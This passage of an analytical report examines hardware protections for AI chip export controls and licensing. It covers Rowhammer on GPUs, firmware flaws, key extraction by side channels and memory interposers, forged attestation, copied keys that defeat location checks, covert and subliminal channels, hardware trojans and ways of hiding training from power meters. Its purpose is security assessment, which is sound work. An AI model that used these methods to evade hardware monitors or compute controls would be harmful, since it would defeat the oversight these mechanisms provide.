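Memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable, since the A10 showed no flips even though it uses GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards. Defences built into particular memory chips may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues searched only one gigabyte of memory on each card without flips. A different access pattern might also cause flips on those cards, just as theirs worked where earlier patterns had produced only a few.

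The H100 has some advantages. Newer types of memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, correct some errors inside the memory chips, and Hopper and Blackwell cards that support this turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Server GPUs since the A100 can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other people's work. Neither measure rules out an undetected error of three or more bits. According to the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia's notice on Rowhammer lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. None of these studies flipped a bit on an H100, but it is too early to call it immune.

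### Whether firmware stays safe after loading

An attestation report does not show changes made to firmware after launch, and Gu and colleagues describe no later check on the H100. The safety of the GSP's main firmware therefore depends on keeping attackers out of the reserved GPU memory that holds it. The following is inference, because none of the three studies tested it.

A forged page table, as in an attack like GPUBreach, would give access to the firmware if the chip relies only on page tables to keep programs out of the reserved memory, but not if a separate circuit checks every physical address. Nvidia has not published enough to tell which design it uses. In the GPUBreach experiments, the attacker's program scanned about 47 gigabytes of user memory on a 48-gigabyte card, and none of the three attacks involved the GSP's firmware.

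A Rowhammer attack could also damage the firmware directly, because it can flip bits in rows the attacker has no permission to access. The attacker would need to use rows close to the firmware, since most of the flips in the GPUThor tests occurred within 15 rows of the ones the program was accessing. If the firmware occupies one continuous block, only its edges would be exposed, and a strip of unused rows on each side would protect them. There is no public information on whether the H100 has such a strip.

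A single flipped bit in the right instruction could make a licence check always succeed. But most random flips would crash the GSP or do nothing, and an attacker without a copy of the firmware's layout would struggle to find a useful flip. The device identity key should be harder to reach this way than a usage count or licence allowance in the GPU's main memory, because the key is in fuses. Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid the problem by keeping each allowance in its own circuit.

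The existing experiments provide little evidence about how well the H100 separates firmware from user data. All four vulnerable cards belong to the Ampere generation, and Nvidia first offered confidential computing on the next one, Hopper. Lin and colleagues list confidential computing's effect on GPUBreach as unknown. The mode might well block part of the attack, because it stops compute units that use protected memory from accessing anything outside that memory, and the attack needs such access to reach the host.

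### Flaws in the security firmware itself

A programming error in the firmware of the GSP or SEC2 could give an attacker control without any bit flips. For example, if the firmware mishandled a malformed command, an attacker might be able to run code on the security processor. Nvidia's development kit contains 1,588 command types, which suggests that the firmware has many commands to handle correctly.

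GPUBreach found many such mistakes in the opposite direction, where the driver failed to check messages from the GPU. Outsiders could look for these mistakes because Nvidia publishes the driver's source code. They can't read the source code of the GSP's firmware, so they can only guess whether it contains similar mistakes.

None of these three studies took control of an H100 security processor from a workload, but none seriously tried. Gu and colleagues worked with one H100 at a time and two versions of the driver. They read registers, intercepted messages and timed transfers, but do not describe sending malformed commands to the firmware. The two Rowhammer studies attacked memory on cards other than the H100. Together, the studies show how a program might get close to the security processors, but not how hard taking control of them would be.

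Outside researchers have examined confidential computing on server processors much more closely than Nvidia's version. Gu and colleagues cite eight works that found flaws in AMD's version and four that found them in Intel's. One of the eight is a 2022 review of AMD's security processor by two Google security teams. These findings make it unlikely that Nvidia's firmware has no flaws, but they don't show that AMD's is worse, since it has had more scrutiny.

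AMD and Intel have to repair such flaws with firmware and microcode updates. A cloud customer wants these updates as soon as possible because they protect the customer's data, but an owner trying to escape a licence check may keep the vulnerable version for as long as the chip allows. A regulator would therefore have to refuse licences to chips that report old firmware, but an attacker who had already used the flaw to take over the attestation process could make the chip report the new version.

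## Can someone who holds the chip extract its keys or corrupt its checks?

An owner who can't find a flaw in a chip's firmware can still attack its circuits by measuring the signals they give off or disturbing their power supply. In 2025, researchers with physical access extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. No one appears to have publicly reported extracting a device key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

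### How a correctly working circuit leaks its key

Transistors draw more current when they switch than when they don't, and the changing current creates a weak electromagnetic field. When a circuit computes with a secret key, the pattern of switching depends partly on the key. One bit of the key usually changes the measured current or field by much less than the noise from the rest of the chip, so a single measurement reveals almost nothing about that bit.

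If the chip uses the same key many times, an observer can average out the noise. Suppose one bit of the key changes the reading by δ, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. Averaging *n* measurements reduces the noise to σ/√*n*. To get the noise down to a fifth of δ, the observer needs:

*n* = 25(σ/δ)²

If the noise is 100 times as large as the difference, the attack needs 250,000 measurements. Doubling the noise quadruples that number, so a defence that only adds noise slows the attack but doesn't rule it out.

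Some leaks need far fewer measurements. In ECDSA, each signature combines the permanent private key *d* with a temporary secret number *k*, which the chip chooses afresh every time. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can calculate the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r* (mod *q*)

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *z* comes from the signed message, and *q* is a public constant. Only *k* is secret, so a leak of *k* from a single signature can reveal the permanent key.

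### How a fault makes a check pass

A signature check takes thousands of arithmetic steps but ends in one decision, to accept or reject. Without having any key, an attacker who dips the voltage at the right moment can corrupt that decision or make the processor skip the instruction that stops it after a mismatch. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, so the attacker must be able to retry.

Repeating a check can greatly increase the time an attacker needs to corrupt it. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 100 succeeds and the attacker makes one attempt per second. Corrupting a single check then takes 100 seconds on average. If the chip performs the check twice and the attacker has to corrupt both in the same attempt, the average rises to 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. With three checks, it is more than 11 days. These figures assume that each fault succeeds or fails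 independently. One long disturbance might corrupt all three checks, so designers put random delays between them.

With Petrie's embedded off-switches, the attacker can instead attack the blocks one at a time. A successful fault adds to a block's usage allowance, which lasts until the block uses it. With the same invented odds, faulting 10,000 blocks would take 11.6 days. If each licence allows half a day of use, the chip would run for about 4 per cent of the time. With only 1,000 blocks, it would run for about 30 per cent of the time.

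A real attacker might do worse, because any crash that forced a restart would reset all the allowances to zero. But the attacker would do much better if a fault could write a very large number into the allowance. A counter too small to hold more than a few days' use would prevent that.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time computation | The steps and their duration don't depend on the key | Slower operation; differences in power draw remain |
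| Masking | Random numbers hide the values the circuit works with | More chip area and power; a reliable source of random numbers |
| Glitch detectors | The chip resets or locks when its supply voltage is disturbed | Chip area, calibration and false alarms |
| Limits on key use | An observer gets fewer signatures to measure | Refused requests; a counter the owner can't reset |

Ansari doubts that these protections fit into very small circuits, but there is little evidence on how much area they need. Petrie estimates that tens of thousands of blocks with side-channel protection would take up less than 1 per cent of a modern accelerator. He bases this on AES, a secret-key cipher that needs much less circuitry than ECDSA, and scales the area down from an older manufacturing process. The estimate suggests that an accelerator has room to protect a simple secret-key check, but it does not show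 how much area a protected circuit for signing location replies would need.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the chip area the detector takes up. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate per chip becomes a practical problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a 10,000-chip cluster would have almost three a day. An operator could probably accept that if an alarm only cleared a usage allowance, but not if it destroyed the chip's keys. The detector also has to tolerate the sharp changes in power draw that AI training produces.

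Limits on key use conflict with location checks, which become more accurate when the verifier sends many requests and keeps the fastest reply. A chip that signed 100 replies a day would produce 182,500 signatures in five years, not far from the 250,000 measurements in the example above. The owner can also send requests, so the chip itself has to enforce any limit. One compromise is to use the permanent key only to sign a new temporary key each day, and to sign replies with the temporary key. The permanent key would then produce only about 1,800 signatures in five years.

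### Attacks on server memory

The best recent evidence on physical attacks comes from server processors. Intel's SGX protects individual programs from the machine's operator, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All three encrypt data before sending it to memory, which sits on removable modules. In 2025, three sets of experiments used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

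In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer that read signals without altering them. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they could build it from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, and they used it to extract the key that SGX uses to prove a machine is genuine. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes.

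Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which used a cheaper device to interfere with memory traffic. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. It made different memory addresses point to the same location, and Intel confirms that this gave the attackers read and write access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke AMD's SEV-SNP.

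WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then extended its method to DDR5, which current servers use. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that again cost less than $1,000 and can be built with only tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attackers also modified the server's operating system, which its owner can do.

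The attack worked because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. An observer can therefore recognise when the processor fetches a value it has fetched before, even without decrypting it. On Intel machines, this exposed the secret number used in a signature, which let Chuang and colleagues recover an attestation key from a single signing operation. The machines were fully up to date, and Intel's status system rated them as trusted.

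Two of the defences in the table, limiting the number of signatures and using constant-time code, would not have stopped this attack. One signature was enough to extract the key. The researchers also took signing keys from a constant-time ECDSA program in an AMD virtual machine, because the encrypted values it fetched varied with the key even though its timing didn't. AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted data from other software on the machine, but not from a device on the memory connection.

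### The effect on GPU attestation

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how a customer verifies a confidential AI workload by checking two signed documents, one from the server processor covering the virtual machine and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to forge the processor's document. They then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Their workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any confidential computing protection.

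This attack did not reveal the GPU's key or change its firmware. A regulator who sends a nonce to the GPU and times its signed reply can still learn the GPU's maximum possible distance. But the regulator can no longer rely on the server to prove which software controls that GPU. The previous section suggested requiring such proof to stop a tenant from replacing the driver with a hostile version. That could still work against someone who only rents the machine, but not against an owner who can fit an interposer.

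The same attack would be harder on a GPU's own memory. An H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no socket for a cheap interposer. An attacker would have to open the package or find a leak detectable from outside it.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel had said of the two earlier attacks that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It did not plan to give either attack an official vulnerability number.

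Newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode that makes attacks like Battering RAM harder, but it does not stop every attack. TEE.fail works on the same generations of processor by passively observing memory traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

The vendors' position is reasonable for cloud computing, because a large cloud company guards its buildings and has little reason to solder devices onto its own servers. Intel advises customers to consider who physically controls a machine, and says that platform owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the machines' certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that some affected services have begun to accept only processors in known, secure locations.

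That remedy is circular for export controls because it requires knowing where a chip is before trusting its attestation, and a location check relies on that attestation to determine the location. Nvidia's confidential computing mode isn't designed to stop physical attacks either.

### What researchers have recovered from GPUs

Several studies have recovered information about AI models from the signals a GPU gives off. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two from 2026 that used electromagnetic emissions. In one, Xiao and colleagues worked on identifying a model's architecture from a distance. In the other, Horváth and colleagues attacked neural networks from near the device and from farther away. Together with a 2022 study, these recovered models' architectures and weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active.

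A company whose model weights leaked this way could lose a very valuable secret. But the weights are not an attestation key, and they don't let anyone impersonate the chip, change its firmware or forge a licence.

Recovering the attestation key differs from recovering a model's weights. The compute units use the weights constantly and draw hundreds of watts, whereas a small security processor uses the key only occasionally. The chip's owner would also need the exact key, while approximate weights may still be useful. However, the owner can leave the compute units idle while the security processor signs, which would remove much of the noise they create.

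We can't tell from Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements whether this would work. Their probe measured the current to the whole card, and most of the signal from AI workloads was below 20,000 cycles per second. A processor takes many millions of steps per second, so a measurement like theirs is probably too coarse to follow the steps of a signature. An attacker would probably have to measure much closer to the security processor.

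The lack of a published key extraction from Nvidia's security processors is only mildly reassuring. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a fully trusted TDX machine, and as far as they know, nobody had done so before. Nvidia's processors may resist the same effort, but no public test shows that they do.

### Companies, well-funded groups and states

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is the wrong goal, because the right level of protection depends on the attacker. He divides adversaries into three tiers.

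| Adversary | Attacks within reach | What the protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Modified firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-resourced non-state groups | Power and electromagnetic analysis or voltage faults on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Opening chips, probing and editing their circuits, compromising the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

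TEE.fail makes the line between the first two tiers less clear. Ansari treats physical attacks as something commercial firms rarely attempt, but TEE.fail used equipment that any small company could afford, and repeating the attack takes much less expertise than developing it did. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which laboratories use to image and alter chips, are also getting cheaper. Designers should therefore consider what a company could buy from a more capable attacker as well as what it could develop itself.

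Ansari proposes holding states to the standard used in nuclear inspections. A government that signs an agreement might be able to defeat the protections on its own chips, but the attempt should leave evidence. This is more realistic than demanding hardware that no state can break. It also uses the other side's main leverage, which is the threat that the agreement will collapse if a state is caught tampering.

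Cutting into a chip or editing its circuits leaves permanent marks, but measuring its power draw may leave none, and an attacker can remove an interposer before an inspector arrives. Inspectors would therefore need more than tamper evidence on the chip. They would also need seals on the server, its power connections and its memory, or an enclosure that responds to tampering.

Finding the marks can also be expensive, because examining a chip's internal layers destroys a chip worth perhaps $30,000. Examining one chip may be enough if the owner has altered them all, but if only 1 per cent are altered, inspectors would need to destroy a sample of about 300, as in the earlier example of missing chips, at a cost of $9 million.

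### What an attack costs per chip

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how much of its cost the attacker has to pay again for every chip. If developing the method costs *F* and applying it costs *v* per chip, the cost per chip over *n* chips is:

*F*/*n* + *v*

The figures in the next table are invented. Method A costs $2 million to develop and $500 per chip to apply. Method B costs nothing to develop but requires $50,000 of laboratory work per chip.

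| Chips attacked | Method A, cost per chip | Method B, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,500 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $520 | $50,000 |

At $700 per chip, Method A adds little to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. If a smuggler could sell an unlocked chip for $10,000 more than a locked one, the method would pay for itself after 211 chips. The $2 million development cost deters a smuggler with a few dozen chips but not an organised smuggling operation. Method B would cost more than the chip itself, so no ordinary smuggler would use it.

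Designers can also raise the cost of an attack by making it likely to damage the chip. If Method A destroys one chip in ten, an attacker who starts with 10,000 chips spends $7 million on the attack and loses 1,000 chips worth $30 million. The cost per working chip rises from $700 to about $4,100, mostly because of the destroyed chips. This supports Petrie's idea of placing the circuits that check licences right beside the ones that do useful work.

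A government that can't buy the chips legally may be willing to pay much more than their price. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even highly capable attackers to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. But if the work cost $50,000 per chip, an invented figure, 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, half of the $1 billion budget that Petrie assumes for a secret project. Supporting Ansari's claim would require a real estimate of the attack's cost per chip, which nobody has published for an AI accelerator.

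An attacker can get around some rules by tampering with only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips can work together in one cluster. A developer could train copies of a model in several permitted clusters and alter only a few chips to pass the combined results between them. If 20 altered chips could link 10,000, even Method B would cost only $1 million, or $100 for each chip in the combined system. A high cost per chip therefore protects a licence or a location check much better than it protects a limit on cluster size.

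### Why one stolen key must not unlock other chips

The calculations above assume that the attacker has to do some work on every chip, but if the chips share a secret, extracting it from one is enough. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX. They extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to confidential data across the network.

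If every AI accelerator of one model shared a signing key, a $50,000 laboratory attack on one chip would compromise all of them. Spread over 10,000 chips, the attack would cost $5 per chip. The manufacturer also couldn't revoke the stolen key without cutting off every honest owner. With a separate key in each chip, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip, and the manufacturer can revoke a stolen key without affecting other owners.

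Petrie's separate secrets for each block apply the same principle within a chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the chip designs themselves, so that a method developed for one design works on only a fraction of chips. They also note that operators replace accelerators after about three years, so an attacker has limited time to recover the cost of developing a method for one generation.

Giving each chip its own key helps only if the verifier keeps track of the keys. Intel's processors have individual keys, yet TEE.fail showed that an attacker could use one stolen key to sign false statements on any processor. A service that checks only whether a key belongs to a genuine Intel machine will accept the same key from many impostors. A regulator would need a register that links each key to one chip, one owner and one declared location, and would have to investigate when the same key appeared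 twice.

The damage also depends on which key the attacker extracts. On the H100, a firmware update can replace a stolen attestation key, because the chip derives that key partly from its early firmware. The regulator would then have to stop accepting the old firmware version. The identity key, which certifies the attestation key, is fixed in the chip's fuses, so an update can't replace it. If an attacker extracts it, the chip can never again prove its identity.

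### What a copied key does to a location check

As O'Gara and colleagues point out, a copied key defeats a location check, because a timed reply locates only the device that signed it.

In the earlier example, a chip is declared in Tokyo and tested from Osaka. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shanghai but leaves a copy of its key in Tokyo to answer the test, the reply still takes about 9.33 milliseconds instead of the 48.48 it would take from Shanghai. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh, and the signal did come from Tokyo. More servers and better timing would only locate the copy more precisely.

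The device in Tokyo only has to produce signatures in the right format, so one ordinary server could hold the keys of 10,000 smuggled GPUs and respond on behalf of all of them. The register wouldn't show any duplicates, because the original chips would never contact the regulator. An inspector who visited the building in Tokyo would find the GPUs missing.

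## Can hidden signals carry information into or out of the security hardware?

An attacker could use a covert channel to get a chip's key without measuring it from outside. This requires a sender inside the chip with access to the key, and a receiver set up to detect the signal. Researchers have built several covert channels between ordinary programs on Nvidia GPUs, but those experiments did not have a security processor at either end. The importance of covert channels for governance mechanisms therefore depends mostly on what an attacker must already have compromised to use one.

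### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the program's answer but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the programmer. The customer would have evidence if the program gave wrong answers, but would usually see no sign that it had leaked the data.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might store the data somewhere its author can read it later. It might encode the data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount charged on a bill. Or it might use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program measures how the machine's speed changes. Lampson noted that with suitable coding, any effect greater than zero will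 carry the message reliably, although it may do so very slowly.

To block such a channel, the operating system has to control the program's visible effects, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting the channel's capacity. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close the first two kinds of leak with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

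The US Department of Defense (1985) set numerical thresholds for this compromise in its criteria for computers that handle classified information. It called a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems, wherever possible, to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

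These thresholds protect large secrets better than small ones. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes.

### How contention becomes a signal

Two programs that share a limited resource can affect each other, and either can use that effect to send a signal. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early time-sharing operating system, gives an example. A program with access to secrets either fills a shared disk or leaves some space on it. A program without that access then asks for space, and records a 1 if the disk is full or a 0 if it isn't. One bit has passed from the first program to the second, even though the operating system enforced every rule about who may read which file.

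Millen (1987) describes a definition of information flow that covers such cases. Information has flowed if one user can deduce something about another's inputs from the outputs they are allowed to see.

GPUs have many shared resources, including caches, memory and the links between chips. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) demonstrated covert channels between separate GPUs in the same machine. It mentioned Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) as one possible defence. MIG divides one GPU into partitions for different users and gives each its own path through the memory system.

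MIG leaves some resources shared. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* cites a covert channel through a cache of recent address translations that MIG does not properly divide. The survey also found that GPU covert channels had become about as fast as the early ones on CPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated two covert channels over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and a side-channel attack that worked across virtual machines.

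### PAGE404

The latest of these attacks works on Nvidia's GH200, which joins a 72-core processor to a GPU of the H100's generation. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and after it reads one region a set number of times (256 by default), the system moves that data into the GPU's own memory. A set of 256 hardware counters tracks the reads.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that all MIG partitions share these counters. A program in one partition can take over a counter that a program in another partition was using. The second program's data then fails to move when it should, which that program can detect from how long its reads take. A failure to move stands for a 1 and a normal move for a 0.

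Neither program needed administrator rights. Each ran in its own partition and its own software container, which is the strongest separation Nvidia offers on this machine. The sender transmitted 10,000 random bits at about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5 per cent errors. Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5 per cent. A second channel, which relied on delays in the shared driver, reached 8,100 bits per second with 4 per cent errors, but it worked in only about half the runs.

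The same delays also leak information without a cooperating sender. A spy program could identify, with up to 94 per cent accuracy, which of 20 language models its neighbour was running. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers trained its classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. For one small model, the program could estimate the combined length of the prompt and the answer to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

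Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it does not consider them a security issue, because the side-channel leakage is coarse-grained and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that their attack doesn't require the two customers to share a physical NVLink connection, and that on machines with several GH200s, customers can still delay each other's work through the driver.

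Nvidia's first reason fairly describes the side channel, which reveals the model and the length of the text but not the text itself. It doesn't apply to the covert channel, where the sender chooses what to transmit. As for the second reason, an operator who never rents partitions of one GH200 to strangers faces little risk. But such renting is one of the main uses of MIG, and Nvidia advertises that hardware enforces the isolation between partitions.

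An administrator might also miss the attack. *Spy in the GPU-box* suggested detecting covert channels by monitoring performance counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG gives each partition its own counters, so a detector reading one partition's counters probably wouldn't pick up an attacker in another. Monitoring the whole machine from the host might work better.

### From bits per second to keys and model weights

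Errors reduce the amount of information a channel can carry, because the sender has to spend some of the bits on correcting them. If each bit has an independent chance *p* of flipping, and the sender transmits *R* bits per second, the channel's capacity is:

*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*p*))

*H*(*p*) is the share of each bit lost to uncertainty about whether it flipped:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

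At an error rate of 1.5 per cent, *H*(*p*) is about 0.11, so the main PAGE404 channel has a capacity of about 7,500 bits per second (8,500 × 0.89). The next table compares this capacity with the Defense Department's thresholds. A terabyte is about the size of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
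|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 threshold for auditing | 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1985 limit for "acceptable" | 1 | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1985 threshold for "high" | 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| PAGE404, one group of counters | 7,500 | 34 milliseconds | 34 years |
| PAGE404, two groups | 11,000 | 23 milliseconds | 23 years |

The PAGE404 figures are only rough estimates. Nazaraliyev and colleagues' error rate includes missing and extra bits, which are harder to correct than flipped ones, so the true capacity could be lower. The last column assumes a single channel. An attacker who could divide a terabyte among 10,000 such channels would need only about 30 hours, but would also need 10,000 compromised senders and as many receivers.

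The table doesn't show how fast a security processor could leak data, because both programs in PAGE404 were ordinary workloads. But keys are so small that a slow channel would rarely protect them. Even a channel 10,000 times slower than PAGE404's would leak a 256-bit key in under six minutes.

### Security hardware that leaks what it holds

The closest published parallel to a leaking security processor comes from phones. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a "secure world", which handles keys and other sensitive work, and a "normal world" for everything else. *Prime+Count* (Cho et al., 2018) showed that components in the two worlds could communicate through a shared cache, even if a monitor inspected every permitted message between the worlds.

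This required a malicious component in the secure world, and the H100 would need one too. An attacker might introduce it through a flaw in the firmware, an insider who can sign firmware, or a change to the chip's design. TrustZone's two worlds may also share more hardware than the H100's security controllers and compute units do. The controllers and compute units share at least some memory, because some of the H100's security firmware is stored in the same memory as users' data, but Nvidia hasn't published enough to show what else they share.

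A security processor that signs messages for the outside world may be able to leak data without a shared cache, because the signature itself can carry data. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while studying a plan to show the Soviet Union how many American missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The plan relied on signed messages, and the monitored country would want to check that the signing device sent out only the agreed information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that a device could pass this check and still send a hidden message.

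Some signature schemes require the signer to pick a random number for each signature. Simmons's device uses its hidden message in place of that number. The signature remains valid, and anyone who checks it sees only the agreed information. A receiver who knows the device's private key can calculate the message from the signature. For an outsider, detecting the message is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

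ECDSA works in a similar way. In the notation of the previous section, a receiver who knows the private key *d* can recover the temporary number:

*k* = (*z* + *rd*)/*s* (mod *q*)

A 256-bit ECDSA signature could hide up to about 256 bits. If the receiver can predict the signature's nonce, *k*, because the signer derives it from a secret shared with the receiver, the receiver can also compute the private key from a single valid signature. A compromised chip could export its attestation key this way in one ordinary location reply.

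An attacker who controls a chip's signing firmware can already make that chip sign false statements. Exporting the signing key also lets the attacker impersonate the chip from anywhere, even after the owner has repaired the firmware or unplugged the machine.

A hidden channel is useful to someone other than the chip's owner, such as a foreign government or an insider at the manufacturer, and the likely victim is the owner or a cloud customer. An owner who has taken over their own security processor doesn't need one, because they can read out the key directly. If a chip sent 100 location replies a day with 256 hidden bits in each, it could leak 3,200 bytes a day, or about 0.3 bits per second. That is enough for keys or a page of a customer's text, but far too little for a large model's weights. Under the 1985 criteria, that rate would have been acceptable in most settings, though subject to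 audit.

This gives Chinese customers a technical reason to distrust a location check designed by American companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says such a check could not read customers' work, and that may be true of a well-designed one. To confirm it, customers would have to examine the firmware and the random number generator that produce the check's replies, because the replies alone would not show it.

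According to the blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the United States never used the silo plan, and Simmons attributed this to its high cost rather than to the flaw he had found. The plan therefore never provided a real test of this problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of a data centre that would erase signals hidden in timing, analogue variation and network headers. The gateway probably could not erase a message hidden inside a signature without making the signature invalid.

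### A signal that wakes a planted component

Malicious circuitry added during design or manufacture usually has two parts. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls them the trigger, which determines when the circuitry activates, and the payload, which does the damage. Most stealthy designs use a trigger condition so rare that ordinary simulation and factory tests may never meet it. For example, if the condition were one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tried a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

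The hidden signal affects only chips that contain a planted receiver, so the attacker must already have compromised the chip's design or production.

Once a receiver is in place, keeping the signal out is very hard. Even at 1 bit per second, a 64-bit trigger arrives in about a minute. The trigger may not need a covert channel, because an AI accelerator constantly takes in prompts, files and training data from outside, and any of these could contain it. Limiting bandwidth is therefore almost useless against this threat, and inspectors have to look for the receiver instead.

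*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, indicates how small a receiver can be. Forzani designed the receiver for a benign purpose, to let a trusted outside monitor disable or slow a GPU. Ma and colleagues' throttle also needs a trigger.

Forzani's circuit monitors data as the GPU writes it to memory. When it detects a valid 64-byte command, it stops or slows the chip. It checks the command with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject old commands. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model. Forzani tested the logic in two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not manufacture a chip.

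The authentication circuit would take up less than one part per million of a GPU's area. On an H100, that is room for about 80,000 transistors. Checking a command takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond. This low overhead helps designers of legitimate switches, but it also suggests that an inspector looking for a malicious circuit of similar complexity might have to find a few tens of thousands of transistors among 80 billion.

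Forzani also tried to hide the command from an adversary watching the chip's inputs. The monitor encodes the command in ordinary-looking sentences. A program on the GPU runs a language model to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and recovers the command from those numbers.

The disguise failed because both the sentences and the decoding program were detectable. The sentences are unusually hard for a language model to predict, and the decoding program uses the chip differently from a program that is simply running a model. An adversary could screen the incoming text and drop the command, or recognise the decoding program and stop it.

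Other ways of hiding text may be harder to detect, because *STEALTH* (2026) claims to prove that its messages are indistinguishable from a language model's normal output. The weaknesses Forzani found also offer little reassurance against a planted component, since an attacker who put the trigger value directly into ordinary data would need neither strange sentences nor a decoding program.

Forzani's switch also stores a secret key on the chip. Each chip would need its own key, because an attacker who extracted a shared key from one chip could use it to shut down all the others.

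### Workloads that coordinate to mislead a meter

A developer might run several workloads together so that a meter misclassifies training as something else. This doesn't require a compromised security processor, and it usually doesn't require a hidden signal, because an operator who controls the whole data centre can coordinate its jobs through ordinary software.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers evasion by tenants who rent GPUs and by operators who own them. A tenant could split one training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Regulators could detect this by combining the companies' records, but only if each company can recognise training on its own machines.

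Both kinds of evader can rearrange or dilute the work of the backward phase of each training step, but neither can avoid it. This phase takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward phase, so it uses more energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power readings to test how well an operator could disguise training from a meter on a whole facility's power supply. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using only two readings per second.

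They then tried eight ways of hiding training, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with one false alarm per 1,000 runs. If the observations were independent, a day's 288 observations would catch practically every run. The lower figure suggests that a run that escapes one observation is more likely to escape the next, so watching for longer helps less than it would if the observations were independent.

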